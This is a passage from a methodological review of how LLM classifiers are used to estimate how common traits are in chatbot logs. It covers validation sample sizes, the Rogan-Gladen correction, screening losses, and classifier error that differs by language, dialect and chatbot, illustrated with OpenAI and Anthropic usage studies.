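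The second assumption matters here. In a hypothetical example, a classifier finds 95% of health questions that users ask directly, but only 40% of those that come up in passing, such as when a user mentions chest pain while asking to reschedule a meeting.

| | Direct questions | Questions in passing | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public corpus | 90% | 10% | 89.5% |
| Private logs | 60% | 40% | 73% |

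The classifier's sensitivity falls by more than 16 percentage points even though it is equally good at each kind of question in both corpora, and health questions could be equally common in both. Weighting by topic wouldn't reveal the problem, because these questions all belong to the same topic. WildChat conversations probably contain fewer questions asked in passing than the private logs of people who talk to a chatbot all day, because most are a single exchange.

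The third assumption fails more easily than one might expect. WildChat's creators removed personal information with Microsoft's Presidio and other software, while OpenAI used its own tool. If one tool deletes an employer's name and the other keeps it, the same message is easier to recognize as work in one corpus than in the other. The 5,000-character limit can also matter. Suppose someone pastes a long contract and writes "translate this for my mother" underneath. If the software keeps only the beginning, the classifier receives the contract without the request.

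Studies that reuse a prompt often apply it to different input. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used OpenAI's topic prompt but, to save money, labeled each whole conversation from its first five exchanges. A conversation that began with a recipe and turned to programming half an hour later would probably count as cooking, while OpenAI's method would label a late message as programming. OpenAI's validation results therefore don't apply to the new labels, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella were right to run their own check. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* describes another complication with donated logs. ChatGPT exports each conversation as a tree, with a new branch wherever the user edited a message or asked for another answer, so researchers have to choose one branch to analyze.

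People and classifiers may also read different versions of the same conversation. For *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), two reviewers labeled conversations that a model had translated into English, while the researchers sensibly tested the classifier on the originals, which it would read in the real study. The classifier reached a kappa of 0.743 with the reviewers' consensus. The researchers attribute the remaining disagreement to ambiguity rather than systematic error, but some of it could come from the translations. They also found that the classifier did much better when it saw several conversations from the same user, so this kappa wouldn't apply to a version that saw only one.

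*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) is a useful case for the fourth assumption. It applied the ChatGPT study's categories and prompts to Australian conversations in WildChat, without a new human check, because the earlier work had already validated them. Its conversations match the data used in OpenAI's check more closely than those in the original study did, since that check also used WildChat. But the Australian study describes its labels as the dominant use of conversations that may have several goals, while OpenAI's labels describe one message in its context, so a label such as "work" can be right for a message but wrong for the conversation around it.

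Substitutes are still worth using. A classifier that does badly on public conversations is unlikely to do well on private ones, so a public check can reject bad prompts with little effort. These classifiers also depend less on one corpus than older ones did, because researchers write a definition instead of training a model on thousands of labeled examples from a single source. It would also be surprising if a prompt that did well on WildChat, donated histories and feedback failed badly on the logs, since each of these sources is unusual in a different way.

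The strength of this defense depends on the size of the published figure. According to Deming, 73% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. If the true share were only 50%, the classifier would have to mislabel at least 46% of work messages to produce the 73% figure, since 0.50 + 0.46 × 0.50 = 0.73. An error that large would almost certainly have shown up in WildChat. So it is fairly safe to conclude that most messages were unrelated to work, but not that the share was exactly 73%.

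The same argument doesn't hold for small percentages. The study's classifier labeled 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection. If it wrongly gave that label to 1% of messages on other topics, about half of that 1.9% would be false positives, and a check of 149 messages could easily miss an error rate that low.

### The rule of three

A check that finds no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. Suppose people label 200 random conversations that lack a trait, and the classifier correctly leaves all of them unflagged. If its false positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^200. To find the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence, researchers set that chance to 5%:

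(1 − p)^200 = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%. For a large number of conversations n, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. One false positive among the 200 would raise the limit to about 2.4%.

A false positive rate of 1.5% can ruin an estimate for a rare trait. In a hypothetical corpus of a million conversations, 1,000 show signs of a delusion and the classifier finds every one. At that rate, it would also flag about 15,000 others, and only 1 flag in 16 would be right. The actual false positive rate could be far lower, even zero, but a check of 200 conversations is too small to show whether it is. People would have to read 3,000 trait-free conversations and find no false positives to bring the upper limit on the false positive rate down to 0.1%, which is the trait's prevalence in this example.

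For the relationships label in the ChatGPT study, even a perfect result on 149 messages without the trait would have been consistent with a false positive rate as high as about 2%, slightly more than the label's entire published share of 1.9%. It is very unlikely that every message with that label was wrong, since people do talk to chatbots about their relationships, but the check was too small to establish much about this category. If WildChat had the same mix as ChatGPT, a random 149 messages would include only about three about relationships, far too few to measure sensitivity.

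The same arithmetic applies to conversations that a first filter removes. In *Who's in Charge?*, an initial screen kept 110,233 interactions, or 7.35%, for closer analysis and set aside about 1.39 million. Suppose reviewers could read a random 300 of the interactions set aside and found no disempowerment. By the rule of three, the screen could still have missed it in up to 1% of the 1.39 million, or nearly 14,000 interactions.

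The rule applies only to the population the sample came from. Two hundred clean results from WildChat put an upper limit on the false positive rate for WildChat, and that limit applies to private logs only if the four assumptions above hold. Two hundred synthetic conversations may provide less evidence than 200 independent ones, because a model given similar instructions can write much the same conversation many times. In a restricted review of the real logs, one person would need 50 hours to read 3,000 conversations at a minute each.

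## Estimating how common something is with an imperfect classifier

Once researchers have estimated a classifier's sensitivity and specificity, they can use the share of conversations it flags to estimate the share that have the trait. They can do this with the formula epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Let p be the true prevalence, q the apparent prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Since the false positive rate is 1 − Sp, the earlier formula for apparent prevalence becomes:

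q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives q = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for p gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false positive rate from the apparent prevalence, and the denominator rescales the difference. For the invented corpus of medical questions, the formula gives (0.059 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.05, which matches the true prevalence of 5%.

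The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using the estimator when language models grade other models' answers.

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals the flag rate among conversations with the trait minus the flag rate among the rest. A perfect classifier has a J of 1. If J is 0, the classifier flags both groups equally often, so its flags contain no information about prevalence and the formula divides by zero. If J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the apparent prevalence becomes an error of ten points in the corrected prevalence.

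In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the language model Mistral Large grade another model's answers to biology questions. Mistral Large's J was only 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so it may have done no better than chance. Fiedler recommends treating every estimate from such a grader with caution, although prediction-powered inference, a newer way of using human labels, is less affected by a low J.

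The formula can also return an impossible negative prevalence, which happens when the apparent prevalence is below the assumed false positive rate. Either chance has distorted one of the inputs or the error rates don't apply to this corpus. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalog was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Researchers often replace negative results with zero, but a zero produced this way doesn't show that the trait is absent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made this replacement whenever a classifier flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs of review comments as similar.

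Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected figure:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of conversations in the study, and m and r are the numbers of conversations in the validation sample with and without the trait. The first term is ordinary sampling error, which is close to zero in company logs, where n is large. The second is small for rare traits because it contains p². For rare traits in company logs, most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the estimate of specificity.

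An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how large that uncertainty can be. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

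### More than two categories

For a classifier with many labels, researchers replace sensitivity and specificity with a confusion matrix. Each column covers the conversations that truly belong to one category and gives the share that receives each label. If p is now the list of true shares, q the list of measured shares and M the matrix, then:

q = M p, so p = M⁻¹ q

With two categories this is the Rogan-Gladen estimator again, and J is the determinant of the matrix.

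The corrected estimates become unstable when two columns of the matrix are nearly the same, which happens when the classifier can barely tell two categories apart. Suppose advice and emotional support each make up 10% of a corpus. The classifier labels 55% of each correctly, mistakes the remaining 45% for the other category, and labels everything else correctly. Each label then goes to 10% of the corpus, and the correction returns the true shares. But if chance shifted the labels to 11% advice and 9% support, the corrected shares would be 20% and 0%. The total would still be 20%, so merging the two categories would give a stable figure.

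*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists several methods that prevent negative shares, including clipping and searching only among valid sets of shares. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) proposes another, choosing the shares that make the observed labels most likely, which works even when the matrix has no inverse. These methods always return a plausible-looking answer, but they can't recover a distinction that the classifier doesn't make.

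### Rare traits

Suppose 0.1% of a million conversations show signs of a crisis, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Shows signs | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 1.09% of the conversations, nearly 11 times the true prevalence, and only about 8% of its flags are correct. With the exact error rates, the formula would still return 0.1%, but researchers have to estimate the specificity. If they test the classifier on 1,000 conversations without the trait, they should expect about 10 false positives, but chance could easily produce 7 or 13.

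| False positives among 1,000 | Estimated specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 0.44% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 13 | 98.7% | −0.24% |

The uncertainty about specificity alone gives the corrected figure a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, over three times the prevalence:

√(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000) × 0.999 / 0.89 ≈ 0.0035

To reduce the standard error to half the prevalence, someone would have to read about 50,000 conversations without the trait, which would take more than 800 hours at a minute each. Sensitivity matters far less here, because estimating it from 100 conversations with the trait would contribute a standard error of only about 0.003 points.

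A much better classifier still has this problem. Dobi and colleagues point out that when the true prevalence is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives. It publishes uncorrected figures to its internal dashboards and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For a measured prevalence of 0.1%, that threshold is a false positive rate of one in 10,000, which is very hard to verify by hand.

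Medical researchers had the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they tested residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the study's revised estimates of prevalence were 1.2% before weighting for demographics and 2.8% after. One reanalysis gave a range of 0% to 2.1%. The test's specificity was probably around 99.5%, but values from 98.8% to 99.8% were plausible, so it was unclear whether most of the positive results were real.

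A very low published flag rate sets a minimum for specificity, because the false positive rate can't be higher than the overall flag rate as long as the classifier does better than chance. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test in the Slovak mass testing program* used this to find a minimum specificity from counties where few people tested positive. Similarly, a classifier that flags 0.07% of conversations must have a specificity of at least 99.93% on that corpus.

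True prevalence is also at most the flag rate divided by the sensitivity (q / Se), so researchers can often establish that a trait is rare without knowing how rare. For example, if a classifier flags 0.07% of conversations and finds at least half of the real cases, the true prevalence is at most 0.14%. It could also be close to zero, because most of the flags could be wrong.

### Borrowed error rates

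Researchers often have to take the specificity from a different corpus, where it may not be the same because the conversations are easier or harder to classify. Suppose the true prevalence is 2%, the sensitivity is 90% and the real specificity is 97%. The classifier flags 4.74% of conversations:

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0474

With the real specificity, the formula returns 2%. If the researchers had measured a specificity of 99% on public conversations and used that, they would get:

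(0.0474 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.042

The corrected prevalence would be 4.2%, more than double the true figure, and the correction would have removed only about a fifth of the error. A larger public sample would only narrow the interval around 4.2%, making the wrong answer look more certain.

Correcting with borrowed error rates can also give a worse estimate than not correcting at all. If the real specificity were 99% and the researchers assumed 98%, the classifier would flag 2.78% of conversations and the formula would turn this into 0.9%, which is further from the true 2% than the uncorrected figure. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the grader judged one model's answers much more accurately than another's, and correcting both with shared error rates gave a worse estimate of the difference between the models than the raw labels did.

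Researchers who lack a trustworthy estimate of specificity for their own corpus can report corrected figures for a range of plausible values. Edwards and colleagues suggest this, and advise leaving out combinations of error rates that couldn't have produced the observed flag rate. In the example above, specificities from 96% to 99% would give corrected figures from about 0.9% to 4.2%, a wide range that contains the true value.

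### When a first screen removes cases

Strong classifiers are expensive to run on millions of conversations, so studies of rare traits often start with a cheaper screen. The strong classifier then labels only the conversations that pass. In a hypothetical corpus, the screen passes 70% of the conversations with a trait and 7% of the others. Among those that pass, the strong classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%.

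| | With the trait | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Pass the screen | 700 | 69,930 |
| Second classifier flags them | 630 | 350 |

Screening greatly reduces false positives. If the second classifier ran on the whole corpus with the same error rates, it would flag 900 real cases and 4,995 others, so only 15% of its flags would be right. With the screen, 64% are right. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the conversations that pass a screen tend to be the confusing ones. For example, a violent short story could mislead both classifiers.

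The screen lowers the sensitivity of the whole process to 0.70 × 0.90, or 63%. If people checked the second classifier by labeling only conversations that had passed the screen, they would measure a sensitivity of 90% and miss this loss. A perfect correction based on that figure would recover only the 700 cases that passed the screen, and the researchers would publish a prevalence of 0.07% instead of 0.1%.

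The 300 missing cases are hard to find because they are spread among more than 929,000 discarded conversations, about one in every 3,100. Reviewers who read a random 3,000 of these would have a 38% chance of finding none. If they found none, they could reasonably conclude that the screen discards almost nothing relevant, even though it discards 30% of the cases.

It would take less work to check a random 1% of the discarded conversations with the second classifier. The classifier would flag about 49 of them, roughly 3 of which would be real cases, and people would have to read only those 49. Each real case represents 100 in all the discarded conversations, giving a rough estimate of 300 missed cases. That estimate would be slightly too low on average because the second classifier also misses some.

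Dobi and colleagues avoid the problem by using risk scores to sample posts, not to exclude them. Posts with higher scores are more likely to be sampled, but any post can be. They then give each sampled post a weight that offsets its chance of selection, so likely violations aren't overcounted. In production, this raised the share of rule-breaking posts in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11. However, a violation with a very low score gets a large weight, so a few such posts can change the estimate a lot.

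An insensitive first check is especially misleading when it flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, found that an automated check detected only about a fifth of the known types of defect. On one dataset it flagged nothing, and the paper concludes that no correction can recover the true rate from zero flags. That is right if the defects are of a type the check never catches. But if the check caught a random fifth of all cases and still flagged nothing in 10,000 conversations, the rule of three would put the prevalence below about 0.15%.

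### Signs of mental-health emergencies in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) published some of the best-known estimates of rare traits.

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

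For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

OpenAI says these are initial estimates that may change materially, and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on them. It also says its system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. The post doesn't describe the screening steps, give a sensitivity or specificity, or say whether OpenAI corrected the rates for labeling errors, so readers can't apply the Rogan-Gladen formula themselves.

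The post reports that outside experts reviewed OpenAI's definitions and that psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 of the models' responses. These clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. If they judged about half of the responses desirable, that would be a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. But they were judging whether the chatbot had responded well, not whether the user showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, so their agreement is evidence about the reported improvement in ChatGPT's responses and very little evidence about the 0.07% figure.

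The figures for users may be less reliable than those for messages. Suppose everyone sends 50 messages a week, one flagged message is enough to count a user, and the system wrongly flags one message in 100,000. Only a tenth of the 0.01% of messages flagged for psychosis or mania would then be wrong. But if the false flags fell on messages at random, they would affect about 0.05% of users, or five of every seven users in the published 0.07%. The share is larger for users because almost every false flag would fall on a different person, while the real flags would be concentrated among a few people in crisis. OpenAI could reduce this effect by requiring several flagged messages, but it would then miss people who mention a crisis only once.

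Missed cases could instead make the figures too low. In a later post, OpenAI writes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. A classifier that judged each message alone would miss many of these signs. The estimates support the conclusion that only a small share of users show recognizable signs in a given week, but they are not a precise count of people in crisis.

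### Support and companionship in Claude conversations

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. One classifier removed requests to create content, such as blog posts and stories. Another kept conversations it labeled "affective", meaning the user sought interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. The researchers also dropped roleplay with fewer than four user messages. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the original set. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%.

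In the appendix to its study (2025), Anthropic reports checking Claude's labels against people's on 100 feedback conversations. The labels matched 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was content creation and 84.3% of the time on the type of affective conversation. The 15.7% error rate on type isn't directly comparable to the 2.9% prevalence of affective conversations, because confusing coaching with interpersonal advice counts as an error in the check but doesn't change the 2.9%. The feedback conversations may also have included far more emotional ones than a random sample would.

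The 2.9% depends on how often the classifier labels an ordinary conversation as affective, which the appendix doesn't report. If it mislabeled 1% of ordinary conversations, about a third of the 2.9% would be false positives. A hundred conversations would be too few to rule out a 1% false positive rate.

Anthropic also checked whether its categories were too narrow. It asked Claude to identify emotionally significant conversations in a separate sample of 116,015. Of the conversations Claude judged significant, 86% also fell into at least one affective category. Many of the remaining 14% involved medical information, dream interpretation or poetry analysis, which Anthropic had excluded on purpose.

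However, this sample contained only conversations that had passed the content-creation screen. Suppose someone asks for help with a eulogy and, over 20 messages, talks about losing her father. If the screen labeled this as content creation, the conversation would be missing from both the 2.9% and the check. To prevent such mistakes, the prompt lists a personal letter to a friend as something that isn't content creation, but a eulogy is a less obvious case. Checking the discarded conversations for emotional significance would have shown how often this happens.

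The figure for romantic and sexual roleplay is more reliable as an upper limit. False positives can only make the figure too high, and even if the whole process found only half of the real cases, the true share would still be under 0.2%. The most likely source of misses is interactive roleplay that the screen misclassified as story writing.

The University of Michigan describes a later Anthropic analysis in which about 6% of a million conversations asked for personal advice. That study also counted questions about subjects such as personal finance, so the higher figure isn't evidence that emotional use of Claude doubled.

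### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* measured whether conversations could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over value judgments and personal decisions to Claude. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those of the 1.5 million conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 7% as none, mild, moderate or severe on each trait. It found severe potential for reality distortion, such as confirming a user's delusion, in 0.076% of all conversations, and severe user vulnerability in about one in 300.

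For the human check, one person rated 50 English conversations that users had submitted as feedback, on seven traits each. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%. However, a classifier that is within one level can still label a moderate conversation as severe. The paper's analysis of reality distortion covers 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, of which about 1,140 (0.076% of the corpus) were rated severe, so there were roughly five moderate ratings for every severe one. If the number of moderate conversations that Opus wrongly rated severe were only a tenth of the number it rated moderate, about half of the severe ratings would be wrong.

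The researchers deliberately included many conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe. This was sensible because 50 random conversations would probably have contained no severe cases, but it left few ordinary conversations for measuring specificity. Even if none of 50 trait-free conversations had been falsely flagged, that would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to 6%. The low flag rate is much stronger evidence, because it limits the false positive rate for severe reality distortion to about 0.076%, but it doesn't show what share of the flags are correct.

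The paper's examples suggest that some labels have many false positives. The trait "authority projection" means treating the AI as a superior, but when the researchers grouped conversations with this label, the second most common pattern was users making the AI act as their servant. The researchers acknowledge this as a classifier error.

The researchers tested the screen by running the full classifier on 5,000 feedback conversations. The screen had removed 11.7% of the conversations that the full classifier rated moderate or severe for disempowerment. If the same share applied to the main sample, correcting for it would raise the estimate from 0.076% to only about 0.086%. But the test compared the screen with the full classifier rather than with human labels, so it didn't count cases that both models missed. The screen removed 78% of the feedback conversations and nearly 93% of the main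 sample, which suggests that the two samples differ considerably. Subtle cases may be more common among conversations that users hadn't rated.

The researchers warn against reading their rates as precise estimates. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. This shows that rare problems can affect many people, but the true figure could be several times lower if most flags are wrong, or higher if the classifiers miss most cases.

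The comparison between subjects is more convincing. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary conversations on both subjects, more than half of the software flags could be false, but false flags would account for less than half a percentage point of the 8% for relationships and lifestyle.

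## Errors that differ between languages, dialects and groups

Differential error is labeling error whose rates differ between groups. It can create a difference between the groups where none exists, hide a real one or reverse it. A classifier can't create a false difference if its error rates are the same in both groups.

Suppose 5% of the conversations in each of two languages ask for medical advice, but the classifier works better in one language than in the other.

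| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 99% | 96% |
| Apparent prevalence | 5.45% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 95.2% |

For the second language, the apparent prevalence is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.078. A study that only counted labels would report that medical questions were 43% more common in that language, although all the extra flags are false alarms and the classifier misses twice as many medical questions there.

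Good average accuracy doesn't rule this out. If nine in ten conversations were in the first language, the classifier's overall accuracy would be 98.2%. The same error rates could also hide a real difference in prevalence. If the true prevalence in the first language were 7.6%, the classifier would flag about 7.8% of conversations in both languages.

Correcting both groups with average error rates makes the false gap bigger. If the groups were the same size, a pooled check would give a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97.5%. With those rates, the Rogan-Gladen estimator would return 3.6% and 6.4% for the two groups, widening the gap from 2.35 to 2.85 percentage points. With each group's own error rates, it would return 5% for both.

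*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) uses a simulated drug trial to illustrate the problem. The true effect was 1.0. Labels with random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Labels that were more accurate overall, but missed side effects mainly among treated patients, gave 0.37. When the misses were mainly in the control group, the estimate was 1.43.

### Where unequal errors come from

Language models learn from far more English than Lingala or Burmese, so they may miss an indirect request in those languages that they would catch in English. Many users also mix languages, and Hindi typed in Latin letters with English words in between may cause errors in both language detection and classification. Translating everything into English first can introduce other errors, for example by turning an idiom for tiredness into what looks like despair.

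Some categories mean different things to different users. A question about what a dream foretells could be religious practice for one user and idle curiosity for another, and a definition written in English by a few researchers may fit only one of these cases. A language can also be missing from the results. For example, one of the two toxicity measures in *ShareChat* covers only messages in languages that the detector supports.

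### Dialect read as hostility

In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false positive rate of up to 46% from the 2019 study.

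Part of the bias came from the people who labeled the tweets. When annotators knew a tweet's likely dialect, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, later found that toxicity ratings depended strongly on annotators' identities and beliefs. If the reference labels used to check a classifier have the same bias as the classifier, its error rates will look equal across dialects.

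Today's classifiers follow a written definition instead of learning from labeled tweets, but they still have associations from their training text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 self-introductions and 20 messages. Each text had a Standard American English version and an African American English version with the same content. Every model answered yes-or-no questions about each version, with up to 50 repetitions.

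| Label | Average change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models with a change in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

Törnberg argues that no linguistic fact justifies the penalties for tone and education. One could reply that "professional tone" describes a social convention, and that many human readers would also label the two versions differently. The differences in anger and toxicity labels are harder to defend, since the two versions have the same content. A 15-point error would be larger than most real differences in how often two groups of users get angry.

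The direction of the gap is convincing because it was the same in models from nine organizations, but its size in real logs is less certain. Törnberg's texts apply dialect features systematically, so they may contain more of them per sentence than people type to a chatbot. For anger, the gap was statistically significant in only 9 of the 19 models.

In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in 211 short biographies and found much smaller gaps. Names associated with Black people lowered "yes" answers for self-discipline by 6 points on average and raised those for aggressiveness by about 1 point. Removing names from chat logs should prevent much of this effect, but it leaves dialect in the text.

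Törnberg warns that comparing labels with a small human-labeled sample is unlikely to reveal such biases. That is true of gaps of a few points and of any gap the human labelers share. Twenty conversations per dialect would be enough to reveal a 77-point gap, but only if researchers knew which conversations to compare.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that models used to score chatbot replies during training matched human preferences about 4% less often for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream English.

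### Current models across languages

Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, had language models label parliamentary speeches in English, Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian, with all instructions in English. The models' F1 scores were higher in English than in the other languages on average, by 2 to 7 points for three sentiment labels and by 3 to 10 points for 22 topics. GPT-5's gaps were 2 points for sentiment and 5 points for topics.

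The researchers describe these drops as rather minor. That is fair for judging a model but less reassuring for comparing percentages, because an F1 score doesn't show whether the errors cancel out. With the same score, the estimated share of a topic in Serbian could be almost right or several points too high. Parliamentary speeches are also much more formal than chatbot messages, and many languages have far less text online than Croatian.

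Results can vary a lot even between well-documented languages. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), three models marked the names of people, places and organizations in 19 multilingual datasets. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, had an average F1 score of 0.497 against human labels, while people scored 0.741 against one another. The models agreed well with people on a Greek dataset and poorly on a Czech one. They also systematically marked too many or too few names, which changes counts based on their labels.

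*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether models judged parallel content the same way in different languages. The most consistent model, GPT-4o, had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels) of 0.54 on one set of yes-or-no judgments and 0.32 on one set of grades. Newer models may be more consistent. The test is useful because it doesn't require a reference label. If two versions of a text have the same meaning but get different yes-or-no labels, at least one label is wrong.

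Most studies use one English prompt for every language, and the evidence doesn't suggest that translating it would help much. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), on emotional reactions that differ between cultures, found that two models did best with English prompts, even when the material was in another language. In *The Brittle Compass* (2026), a study of Slovak writing about migration, Slovak prompts gave modest gains that were statistically significant only for the task of finding locations.

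In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) used six models to label human rights violations in Russian and Ukrainian posts and English news reports. They translated only the instructions. The F1 scores of the four commercial models typically varied by less than 0.03 across prompt languages. Those of the two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, varied by 0.35 to 0.40, and their false positive rates exceeded 80% with prompts in Lingala or Burmese.

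Nemkova and colleagues conclude that alignment training matters more than size. Their experiment can't separate the two effects, because the unstable models were also small. It also provides little evidence about whether a classifier works equally well on Lingala conversations, since none of the texts were in Lingala.

Translating the conversations can work better than translating the prompt. In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026), GPT-5 labeled Luxembourgish news comments most accurately when they were translated into English. But the researchers had corrected 700 of the machine-translated sentences by hand, which a company can't do for millions of private conversations.

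Researchers often don't check labels in languages other than English. *ShareChat* covers 95 languages, and 38% of its conversations are not in English, but the researchers checked its topic labels only on English messages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used models to evaluate text in several languages or in languages with little training data. It reports inconsistent results, too much trust in the models' judgments and widespread reliance on a single model.

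### Conversations with different chatbots

When a study compares chatbots, a classifier's error rate may differ between them because each chatbot has its own style. *ShareChat* ran two toxicity detectors, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool, on replies from five chatbots.

| Chatbot | Replies flagged by Detoxify | Replies flagged by OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Grok | 3.7% | 6.3% |
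| ChatGPT | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Detoxify rates Claude's replies as the most toxic, while OpenAI's tool rates Grok's as the most toxic. Detoxify scores Claude's replies as more than four times as toxic as ChatGPT's, but OpenAI's tool scores the two about equally. The sample of Claude conversations is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because both detectors scored mostly the same replies. At least one detector responds differently to the chatbots' styles, or the two use different definitions of toxicity.

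Companies often label their chatbot's conversations with their own models, so a preference for familiar text could distort comparisons between companies. Models clearly show this preference when they rank answers by quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions and rank all eight answers to each without knowing who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

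Showing the models who wrote each answer weakened the preference only slightly, so most of it probably comes from the text itself. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence of this in four families of open models. Judges predicted text from their own family more easily, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. The researchers don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

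Awuni and colleagues also show that such a bias is easy to mismeasure. Qwen judges seemed to favor Qwen's answers by 16 percentage points, while Yi judges seemed neutral toward Yi's. But Qwen's answers were better on average and Yi's were worse. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points.

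A classifier can also be stricter than another about everything, so a test of labels has to subtract general strictness as well:

own-family effect = (own classifier's rate − other classifier's rate, on the family's text) − (the same difference, on other text)

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average score of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Sonnet 5 gave the same two sets 0.861 and 0.864. Luna therefore scored its own answers 0.013 higher than Sonnet 5 did, and Sonnet 5's answers 0.022 higher. The difference, −0.009, is a tiny effect in the opposite direction from self-preference. A detailed rubric may have left little room for the judges' own preferences to affect the scores.

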